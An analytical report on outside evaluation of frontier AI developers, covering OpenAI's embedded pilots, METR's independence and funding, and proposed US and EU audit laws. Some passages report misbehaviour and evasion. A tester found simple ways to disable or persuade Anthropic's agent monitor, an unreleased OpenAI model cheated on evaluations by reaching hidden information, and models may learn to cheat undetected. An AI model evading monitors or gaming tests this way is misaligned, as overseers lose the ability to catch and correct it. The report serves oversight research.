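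OpenAI will let Apollo query unfinished versions of models and see the relevant code and datasets, as well as the reasoning and rewards recorded during training, where available. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, states that this access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, threatens security or exposes intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. Transluce can request more access during its six weeks on site, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

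OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce and METR take no fee, though OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and provide its team with devices and desks. Some assessors decline compensation, but OpenAI said in 2025 that its general policy is to offer it to all outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and never to make payment depend on the results.

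Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and may suggest others. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

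**Publication.** Apollo and Transluce will write their own reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask Apollo to cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Both assessors can tell readers if redactions weakened the report. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement.

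This improves on the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, under which assessors needed written approval before publishing their research and the terms of the agreement were confidential. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose redactions either. By November, two assessors had that right, which supports the claim that a company can learn from one negotiated pilot and offer better terms in the next.

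The 2025 contracts treated unreleased models and everything they produced as confidential, and Transluce still can't publish results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public won't find out about the worst behaviour if it turns up in a model that OpenAI hasn't released. This is a serious gap for anyone who shares Marius Hobbhahn's view that the main danger now comes before release.

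Transluce takes disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI executives and the same board committee. If the first steps fail, it can go to the committee directly. This lets it bypass the managers whose work it is examining, but every step stays within OpenAI's own governance. No regulator or outside arbitrator can order the company to hand over a document. Transluce's main leverage is its right to tell the public that OpenAI refused. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a published standard for evaluators.

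### Little scrutiny of public use

OpenAI says these pilots concentrate on models in training and models used by its own staff. Transluce will publish results about released models, but it will assess how well OpenAI tests them. None of the assessors is assigned to regularly sample ChatGPT's recent answers to the public.

OpenAI's September priorities were broader, and included safety cases for public release and tests of safeguards under realistic conditions. The company says that assessments outside the embedded programme mainly examine models that are deployed or soon will be, so it doesn't claim that the four pilots cover everything. Embedding people is also an expensive way to answer questions that an outsider could settle through the public website, although outsiders can't count rare harms across millions of private conversations that way.

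The retailer from the earlier example would therefore get only indirect help. None of the four would notice that its chatbot had begun inventing refund rules on Tuesday, but if METR found that training had taught the model to cheat, OpenAI could correct that before the retailer's customers used the next version.

### The dispute over access

Critics first objected that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce had already acknowledged this in its announcement, describing its access as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to really be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees matter because they show an investigator what she has overlooked. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

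OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and have a procedure for obtaining statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships.

The reply on interviews is only partly convincing. An approved list makes sense for protecting secrets, and an assessor with a specific question about training data can probably name the right engineer. But the list works badly for an employee nobody thought to include, who has noticed something odd and wants to mention it quietly. If Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation can proceed, that employee can't speak without the employer knowing. OpenAI has fair reasons not to open all of its Slack,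 which presumably holds a great deal unrelated to safety, such as personnel matters and customers' business. It could still let assessors search the channels of the teams they are studying.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the company accuses them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside evaluation group, without following the proper procedures. The three say they acted within their duties, and OpenAI denies that it dismisses people for raising concerns. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He has an obvious grievance, and the public evidence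 doesn't settle who is right about the dismissals. Either way, colleagues who saw them will probably hesitate to speak freely to an assessor.

The other main complaint is about scope. Mother Jones pointed out a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that in a truly independent investigation the company wouldn't have the final say on so much of what the assessors examine, or set different terms for each of them. Different terms make the results harder to compare, but they also make the arrangement more useful as an experiment, provided each assessor publishes the terms it worked under.

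The November terms are clearly better on time. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at first had two days on site, and ended up with six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Six weeks, or four months with six people, lets humans read more of the material themselves.

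Mowshowitz thinks the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment, but also that OpenAI picked credible assessors for valuable work when nobody was forcing it to. OpenAI was under some pressure, though. California had sued it shortly before the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and ITPro sees political pressure behind the programme. If pressure produced these terms, OpenAI might offer worse ones once the pressure eases, and nothing in a voluntary arrangement would prevent that.

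EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that Apollo, one of the four assessors, thinks OpenAI narrowed the pilot so far that the team may be unable to determine whether models could act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article includes no reply from OpenAI to that remark. The disagreement may be partly about timing, because OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages and specified access only for the first. But even a complete answer about one part of one model's training would leave most of the four claims untested.

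The complaint doesn't refute the argument that companies should start with negotiated pilots, but it shows a weakness in using them to develop standards. A pilot can show only what an assessor finds with the access it receives, so when a company refuses broader access, nobody learns what the assessor would have found with it. OpenAI would make its pilots far more informative if it gave at least one assessor the access Altman described and compared the results. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader and deeper access in early 2027, but they hadn't finalised the details when Transluce announced the pilot on 13 November.

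## The case for evaluators who take no fee and set their own conditions

METR reviewed, without charge, the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of AI automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of model use, but METR thought the results provided little information about the overall level of risk, given the sample size, the granularity of the questions and their framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

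An evaluator can more easily publish a verdict like that about a company that isn't its client. METR, Transluce and the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, think outsiders should believe a finding only if the evaluator controls its own methods and conclusions, discloses the terms it worked under, and doesn't depend on the company's money. They don't object to negotiating with developers, and both METR and Transluce signed agreements with OpenAI in November. They disagree with supporters of company-chosen assessment about what an evaluator should refuse.

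### Why a verdict alone isn't enough

Investors can accept an accountant's verdict on a company's books without seeing every invoice because accountants follow established rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody has such rules for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, she writes. They do report how their models score on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

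Cotra thinks the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement. If that is right, an evaluator who announces only that the risk is low is mostly reporting a belief. Publishing the evidence as well lets other researchers look for mistakes in it, and they may eventually agree on what good evidence looks like.

Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Transluce, are less hopeful about openness. They argue that transparency alone can't create well-founded trust, because many safety and security details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The two positions are compatible, since an evaluator can publish whatever is safe to publish and readers have to take the rest on trust. The more they take on trust, the more they need to know who could edit the report and who paid for it.

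### Disclosing the terms

The forum brings together several of the best-known evaluators. Transluce's invitation to the forum's public launch in San Diego, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, the research organisation RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, among others. The forum publishes AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions for evaluations. METR contributed to the standard, according to its *Careers* page, and Transluce will use it for its OpenAI pilot.

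Transluce has already disclosed the main terms of that pilot, under headings that would suit almost any evaluation. The retailer's chatbot shows why a reader would want to know each of them:

| Term | How it could distort a report on the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Access | The retailer hands over only conversations that ended without a complaint |
| Compensation | The evaluator wants another contract next year and softens its criticism |
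| Staff selection | The retailer turns down the one researcher who understands refund fraud |
| Escalation of disputes | The manager who built the chatbot decides whether the evaluator may see the refund records |
| Publication | The retailer removes the example that would have convinced readers |

Disclosing a bad term, such as the ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models, at least lets readers avoid treating silence about those models as good news, though it doesn't remove the term. If other evaluators document their conditions using the same standard, readers can also see who got better terms from the same company.

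### The September letter

In September 2026, evaluators published a letter setting out their minimum conditions. Reuters reported in October that more than 200 researchers had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. The signatories want independent control of findings, broad access to AI laboratories, and protection from retaliation.

Companies have conceded more on control of findings than on any other demand, at least in principle. Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

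Broad access is harder to get, partly because companies have real security worries about outsiders. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents at METR in 2026, which it disclosed in August. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and a developer can reasonably ask how it protects those secrets.

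A company could retaliate by no longer inviting an evaluator who embarrassed it, or by punishing its own employees for talking to one. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account. An evaluator can't protect employees of the company it is examining. It can refuse to work with a company that won't promise to protect them, but it then loses whatever it might have learned there.

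### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR takes no compensation for its model evaluations, its risk assessments or its reviews of companies' own reports. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it declines donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models. Its money comes from individuals, foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, pooled charitable funds and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part comes from a contract to provide technical assistance to the European AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, METR secured about $71 million in funding commitments, so for now it can afford to turn companies down.

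METR does accept access to models and free use of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are among the companies that have provided both, and METR uses the free tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This is a sizeable exception to taking no fee, because METR's work consists largely of running agents on long tasks, which would cost a lot at commercial prices. METR itself describes the free tokens as "significant". They are in effect a subsidy that a company could withdraw. METR could replace the subsidy with donated money, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model.

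METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it tries to remove conflicts and discloses the rest in its assessments. Transluce has published an Independence and Transparency Policy.

### What METR asks of developers

METR's October 2026 proposals cover three subjects. They concern what happens inside AI companies, because METR thinks the public most lacks evidence there. METR offers to work with developers to produce and share that evidence.

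One is alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend. METR wants to analyse incidents in which a company's internal models misbehaved, and to find out whether training may have hidden evidence of something worse. Suppose a monitor catches a model cheating 100 times in a month, the company trains the model against those examples, and the monitor catches it twice the next month. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. An outsider who saw only the incident count couldn't tell which had happened. An evaluator who could run new tests on saved versions of the model from before and after the training might be able to.

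METR's proposal on control starts from the more pessimistic assumption that an internal agent might try to do serious harm. To test whether it could get away with this, the evaluator attacks the company's monitoring and looks for places where an agent could act unseen. The work is useful even if every current model is well behaved, since the company will run new models under the same monitors.

METR would also measure how much AI is speeding up the company's progress, a subject on which it had found Anthropic's February report unconvincing. If a developer's models are improving twice as fast as last year, the developer has half as long to notice a problem before the next, more capable model arrives.

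No company has publicly accepted the whole package, including the employee-level access that METR wants for this work.

### The two exercises of 2026

METR had already tried a version of this between February and March 2026, in its first risk assessment exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in public. But the pilot agreements gave them no right to approve the industry-wide report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement.

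That division of power is a clever compromise. A company can keep an embarrassing fact out of the public report, but it can't stop METR from letting that fact shape its general conclusion. The drawback is that readers get a conclusion about the industry that may depend on unpublished evidence, and they may not learn which of the four companies it mostly concerns. Cotra would presumably not accept this as a permanent arrangement.

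METR organised its six main findings around whether agents inside an AI company had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose. The evidence on opportunity is the most concrete. Several companies use AI systems to watch their agents, and METR found that these monitors catch many problems but leave serious gaps. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes a three-week test at Anthropic in which METR's researcher found several fairly simple ways to disable the monitoring system or persuade it not to raise an alarm. The researcher called this kind of persuasion "a reliable, easy to implement single point of failure". Agents weren't yet reliable enough to carry out such attacks by themselves, but the researcher warned that this could become much easier as models improve.

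METR has caught models cheating, but the evidence on their motives is harder to interpret. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly gained access to hidden information that could help it complete difficult evaluations. A model that cheats for a better score might not try to escape supervision even if it could, so Secure AI Now goes too far in arguing that only a lack of capability separates cheating to finish a task from subverting oversight to preserve autonomy.

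METR's second exercise ran from August to October 2026. Among other work that autumn, METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic and reviewed two sections of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In October it also published the results of the summer test of OpenAI's monitors. At both companies, three weeks of testing was enough to find new vulnerabilities in the systems meant to catch misbehaving agents. This suggests that the weaknesses at Anthropic weren't unique to that company, though the testers covered only part of Anthropic's systems and nobody has published a comparable test of the rest of the industry.

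### Dependence without payment

An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the company to give it access again. METR's list of model evaluations has 15 entries between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered only DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese and which anyone can download. METR sometimes evaluates models after release without asking anyone, but it needs consent from OpenAI or Anthropic to learn most of what it wants to know about them.

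Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters, "Evaluators have this very privileged access, but whether explicitly or implicitly ..." An accounting firm that loses a client has others, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so an evaluator that upsets two or three of them might lose access to most of the models it studies.

METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their findings and said that nothing important to their conclusions was lost apart from what OpenAI had redacted. But METR felt this pressure even though OpenAI hadn't paid it. The motive needn't have been selfish, because an evaluator may sincerely believe that a gentle report will do more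 good than a harsh one if it leads to more visits. A ban on fees wouldn't remove that motive, which may be strongest in the evaluators who care most about safety.

Events since May partly ease the worry, because one harsh review evidently didn't end METR's relationship with Anthropic. After METR publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, Anthropic let it test Claude Opus 5.5 before release, gave it further work to review and took part in the October assessment. But this is only one company, and it gains credibility from being seen to tolerate criticism. If evaluators have softened other reports to keep their access, the public wouldn't know unless the evaluators admitted it, as METR and Redwood did.

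In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal and said that third-party evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments on access. It had neither at the time. It now has written agreements, but they cover particular pilots, and a company can decline to sign another.

### Donors and former colleagues

Donors have interests too. METR's stated mission is to warn of catastrophic risks, and its donors presumably think such risks are serious. They may be less keen to fund an organisation that keeps reporting that everything is fine. METR's publicly stated rule on donations covers employees of frontier companies but doesn't mention shareholders.

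METR has, however, published results that don't suit an alarmist, such as the much lower time horizon it gave GPT-5.4 after human review. Its donors' influence is also more diffuse than a client's, since there are many of them and none is the company being assessed. Donors probably influence the choice of subjects more than the results. Foundations will fund research on whether AI agents might escape human control, and Transluce also studies child safety and manipulation, but few philanthropists are likely to pay for a weekly check on a furniture retailer's refunds.

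Donations can also stop. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" for a large system of independent testing. METR's immediate shortage is of researchers, whom it struggles to hire despite the money it has raised, according to its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes.

The shortage makes another conflict of interest hard to avoid. The skills needed to examine an AI company are mostly learned inside one, and Barnes herself worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. A former employee may go easy on friends or hold a grudge, and an evaluator who hopes to work at a laboratory has a reason to be lenient with it. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI laboratories, which should make its staff less tempted to leave, but it is unlikely to match the shares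 that a fast-growing company can offer.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction. These are a standard remedy for such conflicts, but a year's wait would do serious harm in a field this short of people. It would be less disruptive for evaluators to disclose the past employers and shareholdings of everyone who worked on a report.

METR and Transluce are nonprofits, which removes at least one temptation: they have no owners who could get rich by selling to a company they assess. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, the for-profit company among its four November assessors, for over $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz relays. Goodfire reportedly declined.

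### Companies that say no

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's conditions can refuse them and hire someone less demanding, or nobody. xAI has given METR access and tokens, but it wasn't among the four companies that joined METR's first exercise.

Even a willing company may accept the conditions only from evaluators it already knows. Anthropic told Reuters in October that outside reviewers it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from firms new to it. METR can insist on its independence because it is well known and well funded, but a new group with six staff would probably have to take the terms it was offered. A published standard gives the new group something to cite in negotiations, but doesn't let it force a company to agree.

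The evaluators mostly concede this. METR wants periodic outside assessment of internal AI use to become normal across the industry, and presents its exercises as pilots. Transluce writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight", and it plans to continue its public research and help other researchers get access. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose a body to oversee the auditors. This body would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Under that proposal, evaluators would give up some freedom to set their own conditions.

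## The case for licensed private auditors required by law

An evaluator can turn down a developer's terms but can't make the developer accept better ones, as a law can. Supporters of the third view want legislatures to make large AI developers admit an outside auditor. They also want government to license the auditors and withdraw the licence from bad ones. The auditors would be private firms and nonprofits, like the accountants who check the books of listed companies.

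### Private auditors with something to lose

Private organisations can grow quickly. Vals AI roughly quadrupled its staff during 2026. A private firm that needs a hacking expert can offer whatever salary it takes, while a government agency usually has to wait for a budget and keep to a pay scale. Brundage and colleagues argue that with an industry of private auditors, the public would not have to depend entirely on government for expertise, capacity and speed. Auditors could also specialise. Where no single organisation knows enough about both bioweapons and computer security, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or joint teams.

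They also point out that companies already let outsiders see sensitive material when they have to. Financial auditors, would-be buyers and hired security testers all get access under controlled terms, so a developer can hardly claim that outside inspection is impossible in principle.

Licensing gives auditors a reason to resist clients who want a favourable report. An auditor that is too lenient could lose its licence, and with it all its work of this kind. Without licensing, it would risk only its reputation, and the client may be the only one who knows about the leniency. The threat of losing a licence may still not be strong enough when the client also pays for the audit.

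### How an independent verification organisation would work

Fathom, which developed the model of independent verification organisations (IVOs), describes itself as a nonprofit funded by philanthropists that takes no donations from corporations. A staff analysis, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), lists Fathom as the source of that state's bill on IVOs. Fathom also supports the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill numbered H.R. 9925, which works out the model in detail:

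1. Congress sets the goal. A developer must reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It must also have certain causes, such as help with making a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.
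2. The Commerce Department licenses the auditors. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would write the rules within 180 days. Each applicant submits a plan with its tests, its staff's qualifications, its way of getting faults corrected, and its method for keeping up with the technology. The Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
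3. The developer hires a licensed IVO.
4. The IVO inspects the company. It can ask for unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems, and it covers models that the company uses only internally.
5. The IVO reports at least every six months. The Under Secretary and the developer receive the report at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first.
6. The developer answers within 14 days. The IVO then has a week to give its opinion on whether the promised corrections are enough.

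The IVO also has duties between reports. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. If it concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's release, internal use or development.

The goal may be the weakest part of this design. Two IVOs could get the same results from the same tests and still disagree about whether a model passes, because one expects it to cure more diseases. A model could also pass despite being more dangerous than one that failed, because it is much more useful. Congress would in effect leave a large political judgement to the IVOs and the official who approves their methods.

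The original Californian proposal was voluntary, so it needed to give companies a reason to take part. According to the summaries of the bill's successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 bill would have had the Attorney General designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. This presumption would have been very valuable to a company facing lawsuits, but if a certifier had been careless, victims would still have had to rebut it in court.

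Legislators removed the presumption. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. The federal bill instead compels developers with fines, which can reach $1 million a day for a very large developer that fails to hire an IVO or denies it access.

The federal bill does give legal protection to the IVO itself. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This is sensible, because a firm with 40 employees could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work if it were liable for one. But the immunity removes most of the pressure lawsuits would put on a careless auditor, so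 nearly all the discipline has to come from the licence.

### Can the threat of losing a licence work?

Under the federal bill, an IVO would lose its licence if it departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception is a good rule because it rewards an auditor for documenting the problems it finds.

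Waiting for disasters would be a poor way to find careless auditors, however. Suppose a careless IVO has three clients, each with a 1% chance per year of a visible catastrophe. The numbers are invented, and a real risk that high would be alarming. The chance that the IVO gets through five years without a catastrophe is still

$$0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$$

or 86%. The Under Secretary would have to catch it some other way, by checking its work. The bill provides for this by allowing extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, so a second IVO could repeat what the first one did. But someone in government has to decide when to order a repeat and which of two conflicting reports to believe.

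Under licensing, the state would still need its own experts, but it should need fewer than if it did all the inspections itself, since checking a handful of licensees is less work than continuously examining every developer. Brundage and colleagues would give the job of overseeing the auditors to a specialised nonprofit modelled on the body that oversees American company auditors.

A shortage of auditors would weaken the threat further. The federal duty starts a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that has room for a client. Licensing one firm could therefore bring the duty into force for every very large developer, and if that firm remained the only one, the government could hardly close it without suspending the whole system. Accounting regulators face a similar problem. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its audits of the energy company Enron, only four very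 large accounting firms were left, and regulators have had reason to worry about losing another. The bill's sponsors evidently foresaw this, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs there are and whether they can meet demand.

### The American laws and bills compared

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California followed on 9 September with SB 813, which creates an official designation for IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

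The federal bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July and had seen no further action by early September. On 10 September, the regulatory news service MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), dated 25 November, still refers to federal audit requirements as proposals.

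The bill contains two separate duties. "Large" developers would need a yearly audit, and "very large" ones would need an IVO as well.

| | Federal bill: yearly audit | Federal bill: IVO | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Auditors; SB 813 obliges no developer to hire one |
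| Frequency | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months | Every year | IVOs report on their own methods every year |
| Access | Records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | Records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | Materials, as reasonably necessary | SB 813 gives no right of access |
| Independence | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; pay can't depend on the result | The IVO must show independence from the AI industry and report its funding | Same as the federal yearly audit | IVOs can charge market rates, but pay can't depend on the result; registered auditors can't seek a job with the client during the audit |
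| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Criteria for IVOs and details of registered auditors |
| Start | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the first IVO with capacity gets its licence | 1 January 2028 | IVO criteria by 1 January 2028; register by 1 January 2029 |

The federal bill and the Illinois act apply only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The Illinois details come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, so the final act may differ on some points. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the signed act takes effect in two stages, with most provisions starting on 1 January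 2027.

Illinois requires audits but doesn't license the auditors, while California's law provides for designating auditors that no developer is required to use. Only the federal bill would do both, and it isn't law. The two state laws could still work together, since a developer facing an Illinois audit might hire an IVO designated by California to show that its auditor is competent. But the Illinois requirement takes effect on the same day as California's deadline for having its criteria ready, so the first Illinois auditors may not have a designation.

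The yearly audits check a company mainly against its own published safety framework. If the furniture retailer promised that staff would approve every refund above $10,000, it would pass such an audit easily, because few refunds are that large. An IVO would have to judge whether the promise was adequate. That judgment is more useful but harder to make, and the auditor has a weaker basis for defending it when the company disagrees.

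The federal bill gives both kinds of auditor access to personnel, while the engrossed Illinois text mentions only materials. An Illinois auditor could read the developer's incident log but might have no right to interview the engineer who wrote it. For the yearly audits, both texts allow the company to restrict note-taking and to require that auditors read documents on its premises.

Requiring independence "from the artificial intelligence industry" is stricter than requiring no financial interest in one client, but it isn't clear which auditors it would exclude. METR takes no fees from developers but accepts free use of their models. A consulting firm may have no stake in the developer it audits and still earn millions helping other AI companies. The Under Secretary would have to settle such cases in the rules.

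Earlier versions of California's AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The final summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists neither bar, though it does include the ban on seeking a job during the audit and a ban on any relationship that would be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity. Dropping the waiting periods is understandable when trained people are so scarce, but an auditor may now be able to discuss a job with a client within days of finishing the report.

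Once the register opens, the public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the state can remove the auditor from it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the responsible agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5–10 million a year.

A yearly audit is also a weak form of monitoring. It can check whether the developer runs a sound monitoring system, but it won't catch a model that starts misbehaving the week after the auditor leaves. An IVO comes closer to continuous monitoring because it has a duty to keep watching and to correct its own findings. But it would be looking for catastrophes, so the retailer's customers couldn't rely on it to find an invented returns policy.

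### What Europe already requires

The European Union has more experience of compulsory private auditing, though it concerns online platforms. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether they meet their duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing risks to users' rights and to children. It can demand data, visit premises and question the company. Its opinion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the platform has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

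The independence rules broadly resemble those that California dropped. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so for the next 12, and must stop auditing the platform after ten consecutive years. Platforms publish the reports and can remove confidential information, but regulators receive the full text.

The platforms published the first reports in late 2024, a little over a year after their duties began. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the auditing. This supports the claim that private auditors will appear quickly once a law creates paying clients, but it doesn't establish that they did the audits well. A firm can staff an audit of complaint procedures with its existing employees, but it would find far fewer people who can tell whether a model is hiding its reasoning.

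The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose very large-scale risks. Companies can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one they have already assessed, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. They also promise to give enough outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model, its chains of thought, and a version with few safeguards.

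This access after release is closer to monitoring a deployed system than Illinois's yearly audit is. But the Code creates no licence, and the company is the first to judge which evaluators are qualified. The exception for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and find none was probably unavoidable because so few exist, but it gives a reluctant company little reason to help train more.

### Four levels of assurance

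A reader who learns that a developer "passed an audit" doesn't know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this, ranging from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its internal agents do. The levels differ in how much of that claim the auditor takes on trust:

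- At level 1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited period and relies heavily on what the company provides. It might attack the monitoring software for three weeks, while accepting the company's word that every agent runs under it. This was the best current practice when the proposal appeared in January 2026.
- At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and considers the company as a whole. It might compare the list of monitored agents with computing records, and interview staff about what happens after an alarm.
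- At level 3, the auditor takes still fewer things for granted. It might keep its own connection to the monitoring records and check them throughout the year.
- At level 4, the auditor can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. It would have to know, for example, that the company wasn't running a second set of agents on computers it had never mentioned.

The examples are only illustrative, but the proposal lists the kinds of evidence an auditor needs as the level rises, including access to the inside of models, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, management decisions, and staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and want research and trials to change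 that.

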